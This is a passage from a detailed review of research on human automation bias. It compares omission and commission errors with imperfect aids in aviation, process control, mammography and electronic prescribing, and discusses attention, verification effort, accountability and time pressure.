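The average could also stay at 1.0 even though attention had caused the errors, if advice made people attend more to whatever supported it and less to whatever contradicted it. To rule this out, researchers would have to let participants examine the raw data before they received any advice. Participants could first record what the data showed, which answer they favoured and how sure they were. The display would then disappear, and the aid would give its recommendation along with a randomly assigned but truthful statement that it was right 75% or 95% of the time.

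On average, the two groups would have paid the same attention to the raw data, because they wouldn't yet know how reliable the aid was. If participants with the 95% reliable aid followed more wrong advice, the difference would have to come from how they weighed the advice. Their recorded confidence would also show whether they had weighed it well. A well-calibrated participant who was 99% sure of a reading should overrule a 95% reliable aid, while one who was 71% sure should usually follow it.

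A third group would see the advice from the start, as people normally do, and answer the same questions about the raw data at the moment of decision. If they misreported the data more often than the others, the advice must have changed what they looked at or how they interpreted it. If they reported the data just as accurately but still followed wrong advice, they would be discounting the data.

Recording a judgment first may itself make people more resistant to bad advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. The effect could come from attention, since early advice may direct people towards particular details of a case, or from judgment, since people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down. Here too, answers about the raw data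 from the group that saw advice from the start would show whether its members had missed the relevant details or had seen them but trusted the aid more.

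## Missing warnings compared with wrong advice

In the 2010 model, how the automation fails determines whether a lapse of attention leads to an omission error or a commission error. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same history with an aid and changing only how it finally fails.

### The first failure after a perfect run

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared missing advice with wrong advice in a simulated process control task, much like the AutoCAMS life-support simulation. Participants with an aid first worked through several faults that it diagnosed correctly. At the next fault, the aid unexpectedly gave one group no advice and the other group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

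Correct advice made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced participants' workload. When the aid failed, speed, accuracy and workload all got worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. When the advice was missing, participants took longer and were only modestly less accurate. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency.

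In earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice, participants had more reason to expect one failure than the other, so a difference in their responses could have come from their expectations. This comparison avoids that problem because both failures were a surprise.

The control group matters because losing an aid makes the job harder for anyone. Relying on the aid has hurt performance only if people who lose it do worse than people who never had it. Even then, the cause could be something other than inattention. People who have been receiving diagnoses have had less practice at making their own, and some may wait for advice that never comes.

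Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, tried to change attention directly in a similar task, using different instructions meant to make some participants feel more engaged and accountable than others. After several routine faults, the aid failed just as a new fault occurred. Participants diagnosed and managed this fault significantly worse, but the two groups differed in few respects. If inattention were the main reason people do worse when an aid fails, the more attentive group should have coped better. However, instructions often fail to change what people do, as Skitka found with the "Verify" prompt.

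A missing diagnosis is also easier to notice than a missing alarm, because the operator already knows there is a fault and expects a diagnosis. The experiment may therefore underestimate the harm of missing warnings in monitoring jobs, where operators have no cue to start looking.

### How one lapse can have two different costs

The same lapse of attention can have different consequences, so the large difference in damage between wrong advice and missing advice doesn't show that they work through different mechanisms. Let *c* be the chance that a person isn't attending to the raw data when the aid fails, and *g* the chance that this lapse leads to a wrong diagnosis. The lapses then add *c* × *g* to the error rate.

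When the advice is wrong, an inattentive person has a wrong answer ready to accept, so *g* might be 0.9. When there is no advice, the same person has to work out an answer from the raw data. They start late but usually get it right, so *g* might be 0.2. If 40% of people are inattentive in each case, wrong advice adds 36 percentage points to the error rate and missing advice adds only 8. Missing advice would also slow people down, as it did in the experiment.

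A better test is to vary *c* and see whether both error rates change. If an intervention halves the number of lapses, errors caused by wrong advice fall from 36% to 18%, and errors caused by missing advice fall from 8% to 4%. Both rates fall by half, but someone who looked only at percentage points would think the intervention worked well against the first kind of error and hardly at all against the second.

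In Skitka's training experiment, explaining the errors to students reduced their commission errors by about a third but did not significantly change their omission errors. Omission errors averaged only 1.85 out of six, so a reduction of a third would have been about 0.6 of an error, which is half the size of the change in commission errors and harder to detect. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the two kinds of error have separate causes than it first appears.

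The results of Wickens and colleagues also fit a mixed account, in which wrong advice causes errors through inattention and also by impairing judgment. For instance, it could slow the build-up of evidence for the right answer, as Strickland and colleagues found with pairs of aircraft. Missing advice can't do this, because it doesn't favour any answer. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to record which readings people opened in both groups. If the groups checked equally thoroughly and the group given wrong advice still made far more errors, the extra errors would have to come from the advice's effect on judgment.

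Designers can use the difference in size without knowing its cause. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when it is less confident. It could also withhold its advice entirely. Let *R*, *W* and *G* be a person's accuracy with right advice, with wrong advice and with the advice gone. If the aid's chance of being right is *p*, giving advice improves average accuracy when:

p > (G − W) / (R − W)

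With invented values of 95% for *R*, 45% for *W* and 80% for *G*, the aid should give advice only when that advice is at least 70% likely to be right. If wrong advice did less harm and *W* were 70%, the threshold would fall to 40%. The formula assumes that people notice when the aid withholds advice. If they instead take the absence of advice to mean that all is well, withholding it could lead to omission errors.

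### Missed cancers and false prompts

Researchers can make the same comparison in breast screening, where the people using the software are experienced professionals. A radiologist examines breast X-rays (mammograms) and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Software can mark areas that look suspicious. The radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a cancer that the software failed to mark, and a commission error by calling back a healthy woman because of a false mark.

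Alberdi and colleagues studied an early program of this kind in 2004. Twenty readers assessed 60 sets of mammograms with its output, and 19 others assessed the same sets without it. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers chose unusually many cancers for which the output was wrong. The readers with the output detected a smaller share of the cancers, and the gap was widest for the cancers the program had not marked correctly.

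In 2008, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed reports from an earlier evaluation to see how readers had judged individual features of each image. Readers were less likely to detect a sign of cancer if the program had not marked it, and more likely to classify a harmless feature as cancer if the program had marked it. Counting only whether the final decision was correct can hide these errors. In about 13.5% of the decisions to call back a woman who had cancer, readers were responding to a feature other than the cancer. A reader who overlooked the tumour but was misled by a false mark nearby would have made both errors, and the decision would still have been counted as correct.

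A more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), added eye tracking. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system marked any area it scored at ten or above on a suspicion scale from zero to 100. It missed a cancer in 14 cases, marked healthy tissue in 14, and was right in the other 32.

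The table gives the share of women that the median reader called back when the AI was wrong. The counts are calculated here from the published percentages.

| Type of case | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the AI missed | 71% (10 of 14) | 39% (5 or 6 of 14) |
| Healthy tissue that the AI marked | 79% (11 of 14) | 61% (8 or 9 of 14) |

Readers got worse at detecting cancers the AI had missed, as we would expect if the lack of a mark reassured them. Their *sensitivity* (the share of these cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. But they got better at clearing the healthy women, although the AI had marked something in every case. Their *specificity* (the share of these women they cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

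Readers looked less in both situations. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. In cases with false marks, their fixations averaged 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues' abstract reports them for the false marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, also quotes Taib and colleagues describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of those marks.

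So less looking went with worse decisions in one set of cases and better decisions in the other. This result contradicts the attentional account if that account means that less looking always leads people to accept what the automation indicates. However, there are several reasons not to rely on the result so heavily.

The AI's marks on healthy women's mammograms may not have been recommendations to call the women back. The threshold for a mark was ten out of 100, so many marks could have had low scores. AuntMinnie reproduces one normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with a score of 35% and one with a score of 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on this image without AI, but only two did with it. A radiologist worried about an area might reasonably find a score of 10% reassuring. Readers could therefore have cleared more healthy women by following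 the AI, even though the experiment counts those cases as AI errors.

Readers may also have become more reluctant to call women back. They called women back less often in both sets of cases, which automatically lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Unaided reading always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of being in the second round. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* examines how detection declines during experiments that contain far more lesions than normal practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* likewise warns that a reading list with an unusual share of cancers may subconsciously change how readily a radiologist flags a case.

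The drop was larger for the cancers that the AI missed (32 percentage points) than for the healthy tissue it marked (18), so a uniform change in caution probably doesn't fully explain it. Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 result also points to a real effect of missing marks. They used different readers with and without the program, so reading order can't explain the gap, although a difference in skill could. The two experiments have different weaknesses, but they agree about missed cancers in a way that they don't about false marks.

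The changes in gaze are also very small. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks, so a fall from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second amounts to less than one fixation per case. People normally make two or three fixations a second, so the count presumably covers only certain areas of the image. Even so, the fixation rate fell by about 6% while sensitivity fell by almost half. Fewer fixations could explain this loss of sensitivity only if the missing ones would have landed on the cancer. Otherwise, most of the effect must come from how readers interpreted what they saw.

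A long run of good advice can't explain the results either, because the AI was right in only 53% of the cases and Hall reports that the readers had limited experience with such systems. Any trust that contributed to their errors probably came from their existing beliefs about AI rather than from the learned carelessness in the 2010 model.

Whether a missed cancer counts as missing or wrong advice depends on what the AI displays. If the software only marks suspicious areas, the radiologist gets no warning. If it scores every case, the radiologist gets explicit advice that the case is probably normal. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with mammograms, used suggestions on a standard scale of suspicion. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and wrong 72% of the time when it was wrong. Their errors followed the suggestions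 both towards finding too much and towards finding too little. Some of the difference in accuracy could reflect how difficult the cases were, but the result suggests that a wrong "all clear" can mislead radiologists much as a wrong warning can. The line between omission and commission errors may therefore sometimes depend on the design of the display.

### When looking less helps

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), studied how a mostly helpful AI system affects radiologists' gaze. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without the system. It assigned each examination to a risk category, and radiologists could click a button to see the areas it had marked.

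With AI, the readers' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, while the time they spent looking at lesions rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Their total reading time did not change significantly. Their accuracy improved, with the area under the curve rising from 0.93 to 0.97. This measure combines sensitivity and specificity, and is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen woman without it.

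The AI helped the radiologists look in the right places while examining less of the image overall, which could be mistaken for complacency. The same shift would be harmful when the AI misses a cancer, because the lesion would then lie in the part of the breast they examined less. An average over all cases can't show how often this happened.

The button may have offered some protection. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes Gommers and colleagues' suggestion that radiologists searched as usual until they clicked it, and only then concentrated on the marked areas. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses earlier research in which people relied too heavily on such marks, particularly when the marks were visible from the start instead of after an initial decision.

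AI doesn't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, readers took longer when the AI's marks were on the screen. They found lesions sooner and looked at them for longer, but they also covered more of the lungs. Whether marks replace a person's own search or add to it seems to depend on the task and the display.

Gaze can also help to sort missed lesions by cause. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a method that Kundel and Nodine developed with chest X-rays:

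- A *search error* occurs when the radiologist never looks at the lesion.
- A *recognition error* occurs when the radiologist looks within 2.8 degrees of it, but for less than 600 milliseconds.
- A *decision error* occurs when the radiologist looks for longer than that and still doesn't report it.

About 30% of the misses in their study were search errors, 25% were recognition errors, and 45% were decision errors. These correspond roughly to incomplete checking, looking without seeing, and misjudging what was seen. The radiologists had no aid, so people often make decision errors without one. Someone who stares at a tumour and dismisses it while using AI therefore hasn't necessarily discounted it because of the AI. To attribute such errors to the automation, researchers need to show that their share rises when the automation is wrong.

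The 600-millisecond limit is a convention. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that different abnormalities take different lengths of time to recognise, so a single limit may misclassify errors. A radiologist could identify an obvious mass in 400 milliseconds and judge it harmless, or look at a faint one for a full second without distinguishing it from the surrounding tissue.

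Gommers and colleagues applied this classification to the cancers their radiologists missed and found no significant difference between reading with and without AI. If AI mainly made people stop searching, search errors should have become more common. However, there were only 165 misses without AI and 115 with it, spread over 12 readers and three classes. The AI was also accurate enough that probably few of these misses followed its mistakes. It would be more informative to compare errors on cancers that an AI fails to mark, and Taib and colleagues collected such cases.

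Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening than in any of these experiments. Cancers made up half of the cases in Gommers and colleagues' experiment and two thirds in Taib and colleagues'. The Dutch screening programme detected cancer in about 0.72% of the women it screened in 2024, according to Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Omission errors may therefore be more common in practice than in the laboratory. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites evidence that an aid's marks reduce the effect of rarity when they are accurate and increase the number of missed cancers when they aren't.

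### Relying on silence and complying with alarms

In research on warning systems, Joachim Meyer distinguished *reliance* (staying passive while an alarm is silent) from *compliance* (acting when it sounds). Too much reliance leads to omission errors, and too much compliance leads to commission errors. If one attentional state controls both reliance and compliance, they should usually rise and fall together.

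But a sensible operator's reliance and compliance wouldn't always rise and fall together. Reliance should depend on how often there is a fault when the alarm is silent, and compliance on how often there is a fault when it sounds. Designers can improve one of these rates at the expense of the other by changing how easily the alarm goes off. The table compares two invented settings for the same alarm, assuming 50 faults in 1,000 monitoring periods.

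| Setting | Faults caught | False alarms | Chance of a fault when the alarm sounds | Chance of a fault when it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 of 50 | 19 | 68% | 1.1% |
| Sensitive | 49 of 50 | 190 | 21% | 0.1% |

An operator who moved from the strict setting to the sensitive one would have good reason to rely more on the warning system's silence and comply less with its warnings. Reliance and compliance would then move in opposite directions, even though the operator had adjusted both through the same process of learning from experience. Evidence that they can vary separately would therefore not rule out the shared learning process that the training experiments with alarms and diagnoses suggested.

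The experiment with simulated drones that Wickens, Dixon and colleagues reported in 2005 can be read as showing that misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Pilots who expected misses relied little on the alert's silence, but when the alert sounded, they turned to the gauges as quickly as pilots with a perfect alert.

False alarms had broader effects. Pilots who expected them were slow to respond to an alert, but they also watched the gauges about twice as much in quiet periods as pilots with a perfect alert. Some of this extra watching was justified because their alert missed one failure, but false alarms may also have made them distrust the system in general.

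Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found the same asymmetry in *On the independence of compliance and reliance* (2007), in which 32 students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of automation. Automation prone to false alarms affected both reliance and compliance, while automation prone to misses appeared to affect only reliance. The researchers concluded that reliance and compliance aren't entirely independent. One possible reason is that people notice every false alarm they check but can easily overlook a miss, much as participants in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment did, and a miss they overlook can't reduce their trust in the automation.

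The 2007 experiment also found that false alarms harmed overall performance more than misses did. Wickens and colleagues mention this pattern in their 2015 abstract as a contrast with missing and wrong advice. The two literatures don't really conflict, because they measure different things. In the alarm experiments, people come to expect a kind of mistake, and the harm builds up as they lose trust in the system and begin to ignore or double-check it. The 2015 experiment measured the first failure of a trusted aid, when the harm comes from too much trust.

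High compliance doesn't show that people accept advice blindly. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid recommended one of two manoeuvres. Participants followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones, so they sometimes recognised a mistake.

### Do the same people make both errors?

Group averages don't show whether the people who miss unannounced faults are also the ones who follow wrong advice. In Skitka's flight experiment, the average rates of 41% for omission errors and about 65% for commission errors could arise whether the same students tended to make both kinds of error or different students tended to make each. The same beliefs about the aid were associated with more errors of both kinds, which suggests some overlap between the two groups, but two scores that each correlate with a third can still be unrelated to each other.

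An experiment like Skitka's could also understate a strong relationship. Each student had only six opportunities to make each type of error, so luck had a large effect on individual scores. If students' true rates of omission and commission errors were perfectly correlated, and both had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the correlation between their scores would be only about 0.55, given the average rates above. With 40 students, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.74, so a researcher could tell that the errors were related but not how closely.

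Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) came closer to the right design in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* by exposing the same people to both failures. Six radiologists assessed 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, first without AI and then three times with results prepared by the researchers. The researchers deliberately made the results wrong for 12 of the images, with eight false alarms and four misses. The radiologists made more errors of both kinds with the wrong results than without AI. But six people and four missed abnormalities are far too few to compare individuals, and the unaided session always came first, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

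Even a large study would need to allow for how cautious each radiologist is. One who calls back many women will often seem to follow false marks but will rarely overlook a cancer, and the opposite is true of one who calls back few. This could make the two errors negatively correlated across radiologists, even if AI made the same people inattentive in both situations. Differences in skill would have the reverse effect, because radiologists who read images poorly will make more errors of both kinds.

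Researchers could remove much of this influence by measuring how each person's errors change when they get the aid. Half of the participants would work unaided first, and half would start with the aid. Everyone would face several dozen missing warnings and as many pieces of wrong advice, mixed with enough correct output to keep the aid believable. If one lapse of attention causes both errors, the people whose omission errors increase most with the aid should also show the largest increase in commission errors. Recording gaze or clicks in the same experiment would show whether those people also checked less in both situations. A correlation between the errors can't establish this, because a favourable opinion of the aid could also produce that correlation.

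## Workload and the effort of checking

If the same lapse of attention causes both errors, people with a heavier workload should miss more unannounced faults and follow more wrong advice. In the 1993 experiment, people missed failures mainly when they had other tasks, which supports the first half of this prediction. Human factors researchers commonly concluded that automation bias, too, occurs only when people are doing several things at once.

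### Automation bias without a second task

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence for that view. They searched for studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while working with automation, and kept 40 of the 890 papers they found. Six of the 40 were in health care. They included only studies whose participants could check the automation and do the task by hand, which excluded errors that nobody could have avoided.

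Lyell and Coiera grouped the tasks, noted whether participants had other work to do at the same time, and rated each task's *verification complexity*, which is how much information and mental effort it takes to check whether the automation is right. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which verification complexity varied within one kind of job. Some participants monitored gauges with marked danger zones, which they could check at a glance. Others monitored raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four types of reading. Performance was worse with the numbers.

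The review found automation bias in single tasks as well as in combinations of tasks. The single tasks mostly involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and they had high verification complexity. Bias in single tasks is a problem for any account in which competing tasks pull attention away from the raw data, because a person with one task has no competing tasks.

A defender of the attentional model could reply that checking is itself demanding. Lyell and Coiera suggest that verification complexity adds up across simultaneous tasks, so a simple gauge combined with a joystick and fuel pumps might be as demanding as one difficult diagnosis. Competing tasks would then be only one way to reach the level of demand at which people stop checking properly.

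The review can't establish this by itself. Few of its studies tested whether people made significantly more errors with the automation than a control group did without it. The diagnostic tasks also tended to be more complex, so either diagnosis or complexity could explain the pattern. And because diagnostic aids give advice while monitoring systems mostly raise alarms, the pattern could also mean that omission errors, unlike commission errors, require a competing task.

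### When is a check worth the effort?

A simple rule, which is not part of the review, shows how one mechanism could produce that difference. Let *p* be the chance that the automation is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* the harm that this would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when:

p × q × L > c

Suppose an error does as much harm as losing an hour's work, and a check reveals 90% of errors. If an aid's advice is wrong 5% of the time, checking it is worth up to 2.7 minutes of effort (0.05 × 0.9 × 60). A person would skip a four-minute check even with nothing else to do.

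Now suppose an alarm is silent and the chance of an unannounced fault in any given minute is one in 1,000. A look at the gauge each minute is worth about three seconds of effort, so a one-second glance is worthwhile. If the person is also steering, and each second away from steering counts as much as four seconds of effort, the glance is no longer worthwhile.

With these invented numbers, adding a second task causes omission errors, while commission errors occur even without one. People make both because checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. So even if workload affects the two errors differently, that is not good evidence that they have separate mechanisms.

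Nobody works this out in their head, but people could learn something similar from experience, as the model's feedback loops suggest. But the rule can explain almost any result after the fact, so to test it, researchers would have to measure the effort of checking before they count the errors.

### Both errors in one prescribing task

Three papers on one experiment give the most detailed evidence on how both errors relate to the effort of checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the error rates, and a 2018 paper examines mental load. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analyses a log of what participants looked up.

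The participants were 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree. Each scenario included a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The students were to prescribe every medicine except any they believed to be a mistake. They could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference, which contained enough information to identify the unsafe one.

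In some scenarios, software correctly warned students about the unsafe medicine. In others, it gave no warning about the unsafe medicine and a false warning about a safe one, so students could make one omission error and one commission error in each. In the rest, students knew there were no alerts. The researchers had told them that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them in the reference.

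In scenarios without interruptions, students prescribed the unsafe medicine 47% of the time without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 77% with incorrect ones. They left out the safe medicine in 67% of scenarios with incorrect alerts, compared with 8% without alerts. Incorrect alerts made both errors much more common even though the students had only one task and no time limit, so omission errors evidently don't require a competing task.

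The researchers also varied the amount of information. Simple scenarios had three medicines and three other relevant facts, such as an allergy or a test result. Complex ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. With incorrect alerts, omission errors were slightly less common in the complex scenarios (75% compared with 79%), and so were commission errors (64% compared with 69%), but neither difference was significant.

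This is only weak evidence against a role for verification complexity. Without alerts, students missed the unsafe medicine about equally often in simple and complex scenarios, so the extra information in the complex ones may not have made it much harder to find. The extra information would also have done little to make a false alert harder to check, since students could go straight to the entry for the flagged medicine.

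Students found the complex scenarios more demanding and spent a smaller share of their time in the reference (19.5%, compared with 33.6% in the simpler ones). But the complex scenarios took about twice as long. Multiplying these shares by the median completion times gives roughly a minute of reading in both cases, so students apparently spent about the same time checking eight medicines as checking three.

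Interruptions had no significant effect on either error. In some scenarios, the program interrupted students while they were reading the reference and made them calculate a dose. They then returned to a screen that still displayed their half-finished order, which may have helped them resume. A brief interruption is also very different from a joystick task that needs constant attention. Researchers could test the effect of competing tasks by adding a continuous second task to a random half of the scenarios and checking whether both errors increased.

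### What students opened before they erred

The log records whether students opened the *decisive* entry, the one for the unsafe medicine or for the safe medicine with the false alert. The counts in this table come from the published percentages. The first three rows cover omission errors and the last covers commission errors.

| Situation | Opened the decisive entry | Erred after opening it | Erred without opening it |
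|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe medicine, alerts off | 113 of 240 (47%) | 40 of 113 (35%) | 73 of 127 (57%) |
| Unsafe medicine, correct alert | 106 of 240 (44%) | 8 of 106 (8%) | 12 of 134 (9%) |
| Unsafe medicine, alert missing | 37 of 240 (15%) | 17 of 37 (46%) | 168 of 203 (83%) |
| Safe medicine, false alert | 111 of 227 (49%) | 51 of 111 (46%) | 96 of 116 (83%) |

Each student contributed two scenarios to each row. The last row has 227 scenarios because in the other 13 the student never entered the safe medicine, so the false alert did not appear. The 2017 paper counted those 13 as commission errors, although the students may have overlooked the medicine.

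Alerts strongly influenced where students looked. Students opened the entry for a medicine with an alert a little under half the time, whether the alert was right or wrong. When the software gave an alert for a different medicine, they opened the unsafe medicine's entry only 15% of the time. The 2010 model predicts this shift in overt attention for omission errors.

The identical error rates in the last two rows are a coincidence, not evidence that the two errors arise in the same way. Students had opened the decisive entry before only 17 of the 185 omission errors with a missing alert (9%), compared with 51 of the 147 commission errors (35%). Getting students to open the right entry could therefore address most of the omission errors, but not the roughly one-third of commission errors that students made after opening it.

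Lyell and colleagues attribute errors made after opening an entry to looking without seeing. But students working without any alerts still made an omission error 35% of the time after opening the decisive entry. Automation couldn't have made them inattentive, so many must have read too quickly, misunderstood the entry or failed to connect it with the patient's history. The rate with a missing alert was higher, at 46%, but it comes from 37 scenarios. If the alerts made no difference and the scenarios were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

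Skipped entries don't account for all of the extra omission errors either. Compared with having no alerts, incorrect alerts led to 72 more omission errors and 76 fewer openings of the decisive entry. If students who skipped the entry because of the alerts erred as often as those who skipped it without alerts (57%), the drop in openings would explain only about 17 of the 72 errors. Even if every one of those extra skips had led to an error, the drop would explain only about 49, because some of those students would have erred even after opening the entry.

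The remaining errors must have come from students who wouldn't have opened the entry anyway. Students who skipped the decisive entry still avoided the error 43% of the time without alerts, presumably from their own knowledge or from another medicine's entry, but only 17% of the time when an alert was missing. They may have thought less carefully about each medicine, which would be a lapse of covert attention. Or they may have dismissed a doubt because there was no alert, like the users Alberdi and colleagues describe, who need a stronger sign before they act. The log doesn't show which of these happened.

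The false alert could also have caused omission errors in another way. Every scenario contained exactly one unsafe medicine, and students who noticed this might have stopped searching once they accepted the false alert, causing them to miss the real problem. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two errors, because both could occur in the same scenarios. Giving some students only missing alerts and others only false ones would solve this.

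### How much time they spent checking

Students spent 34% of their time in the drug reference when there were no alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. These averages exclude scenarios in which the student opened no entry. Students opened at least one entry in 466 of the 720 scenarios, and missing or unusable timing data reduced the sample to 366. The figures therefore describe how long students read once they had decided to look something up, not the total effect of alerts on checking.

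The figure is lowest for correct alerts, when students made the fewest errors. A correct alert shows where the problem is, so students have less to search for. As with the pilots who had a perfect alert, spending less time on the raw data wasn't necessarily a sign of complacency.

Students who made an error spent a smaller share of their time reading. Those who made an omission error averaged 24.7%, compared with 28.4% for those who didn't. Among students with incorrect alerts, those who made a commission error averaged 23.6%, compared with 29.7% for those who made no error. Lyell and colleagues consider it very likely that less checking caused more errors.

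That is plausible, but as in the life-support experiments, people who checked more may have known more, or may have kept reading because they had noticed a contradiction. The differences are also only four to six percentage points, much smaller than the gap in error rates between students who opened the decisive entry and those who didn't.

### Did the errors come from too much work or too little?

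Lyell and Coiera concluded in their review that automation bias seems to increase with *cognitive load*, the mental effort a task demands. But in their own later experiment, students who made omission errors reported a significantly lower cognitive load than students who didn't. There was no such difference for commission errors.

Lyell and colleagues interpret the result for omission errors as a sign that these students put less mental effort into the task. They link this to the idea that people are "cognitive misers", who prefer a quick and adequate answer to a slow and accurate one. On this view, the students relied on the alerts to avoid the work of checking, not because they were too busy to do it.

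But the lower load could equally be a result of not checking. Reading several drug entries and comparing them with a patient's history is tiring, and a student who skips it will find the task easier. Finding an unsafe medicine also adds work, because the student has to decide what to do about it. A rating of the whole scenario can't show whether low effort came before the error or after it.

If reading the entries was the main source of the load, commission errors should also have been associated with a lower load. Of the students who resisted a false alert, 75% had opened the decisive entry, compared with 35% of those who accepted it. For missing alerts, the gap was smaller (36% compared with 9%), yet only omission errors were associated with a lower load. This may be because checking a specific alert takes little effort, while finding an unannounced problem means searching the whole list.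 The lower load would then reflect less searching, and the two types of error would not need separate causes.

Skitka found something like the reverse in her flight experiment. Students who thought the task was easy tended to make more *commission* errors. She asked about difficulty in a questionnaire at the end of the session, so here too the students may have found the task easy because they had followed the aid instead of checking the gauges.

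In Skitka's experiment, students with an aid didn't track the target significantly better than students without one, and they didn't find the session any less difficult. If they had stopped watching the gauges, they should have had more attention for tracking the target with the joystick. Skitka concluded that the aid had not freed enough attention to help with tracking.

This makes it less likely that students moved their attention from the gauges to a more demanding task. They may have spent it on reading the aid's messages, or let their minds wander. Tracking performance may also have been too insensitive to reflect a few saved glances, as may have happened in the 1992 monitoring experiment. Eye tracking could show whether students' gaze moved to the joystick task, as drone pilots' gaze moved to the camera image when they had a perfect alert.

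To find out whether low load leads to errors, researchers would need to measure load before the automation fails. They could record each student's load during several scenarios with correct alerts and see whether it predicted errors when the alerts were later wrong. If a single withdrawal of attention causes both kinds of error, students who were already putting in less effort should make more of each. But a student might report a low load because they were skilled, so the comparison would have to account for how well each student did without alerts.

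### Holding people accountable

If people skip checks to save effort, giving them a stronger reason to be accurate should reduce both omission and commission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and made fewer errors of both kinds.

The effect of accountability is the best experimental evidence for a shared path to omission and commission errors. Accountability increased checking and reduced both errors, as expected, whereas none of the remedies in Skitka's training experiment had reduced both. In the rule for when to check, accountability raises *L*, the loss from being wrong, which makes more checks worthwhile whether or not the aid gives advice.

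It is less clear whether accountability reduces errors only through attention. Students who expect to justify a decision have reason to look at the gauges, but also to think harder about what the readings mean and to be wary of overruling them. Accountability could therefore both increase checking and reduce discounting. The experiment would support the attentional model more strongly if accountable students made fewer errors only because they checked more, and made just as many as other students who had looked at the same gauges.

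Accountability imposed by others doesn't always improve performance. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried it with professional pilots in 1998, it had no significant effect. Pilots are already responsible for the safety of an aircraft, so an experimenter's request may add little to the accountability they feel.

People's beliefs about their own responsibility seem to matter more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly and made fewer errors. The pilot experiment is probably the one Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, so it may not be independent evidence.

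Skitka's data on students fit this pattern. Students who believed more strongly that the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to make more omission errors (r = 0.44), and the correlation with commission errors was higher. But researchers can't randomly assign a sense of responsibility the way they assign instructions. Conscientious people may feel more accountable, check more and read the instruments more carefully, without the feeling itself preventing any errors.

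Similar reasoning may explain why a second crew member didn't help in Skitka's training experiment. Skitka told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring, which could have led each to rely on the other, an effect psychologists call *social loafing*. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties. Adding a second person therefore didn't necessarily add much attention to the gauges, and the experiment can't show whether a co-pilot with nothing else to do would have caught more errors.

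### Time pressure

When time is short, each check takes up a larger share of it, so time pressure should lead people to rely more on an aid. The evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite Rice and colleagues (2008) as finding that people depended more on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022) as finding that they depended on it less.

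Both results are possible under the same rule. Someone in a hurry can save time by accepting advice without checking it. But if consulting the aid also takes time, they may find it quicker to ignore the aid and judge for themselves. Whether they give up the aid or the raw data depends on which is easier to read.

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

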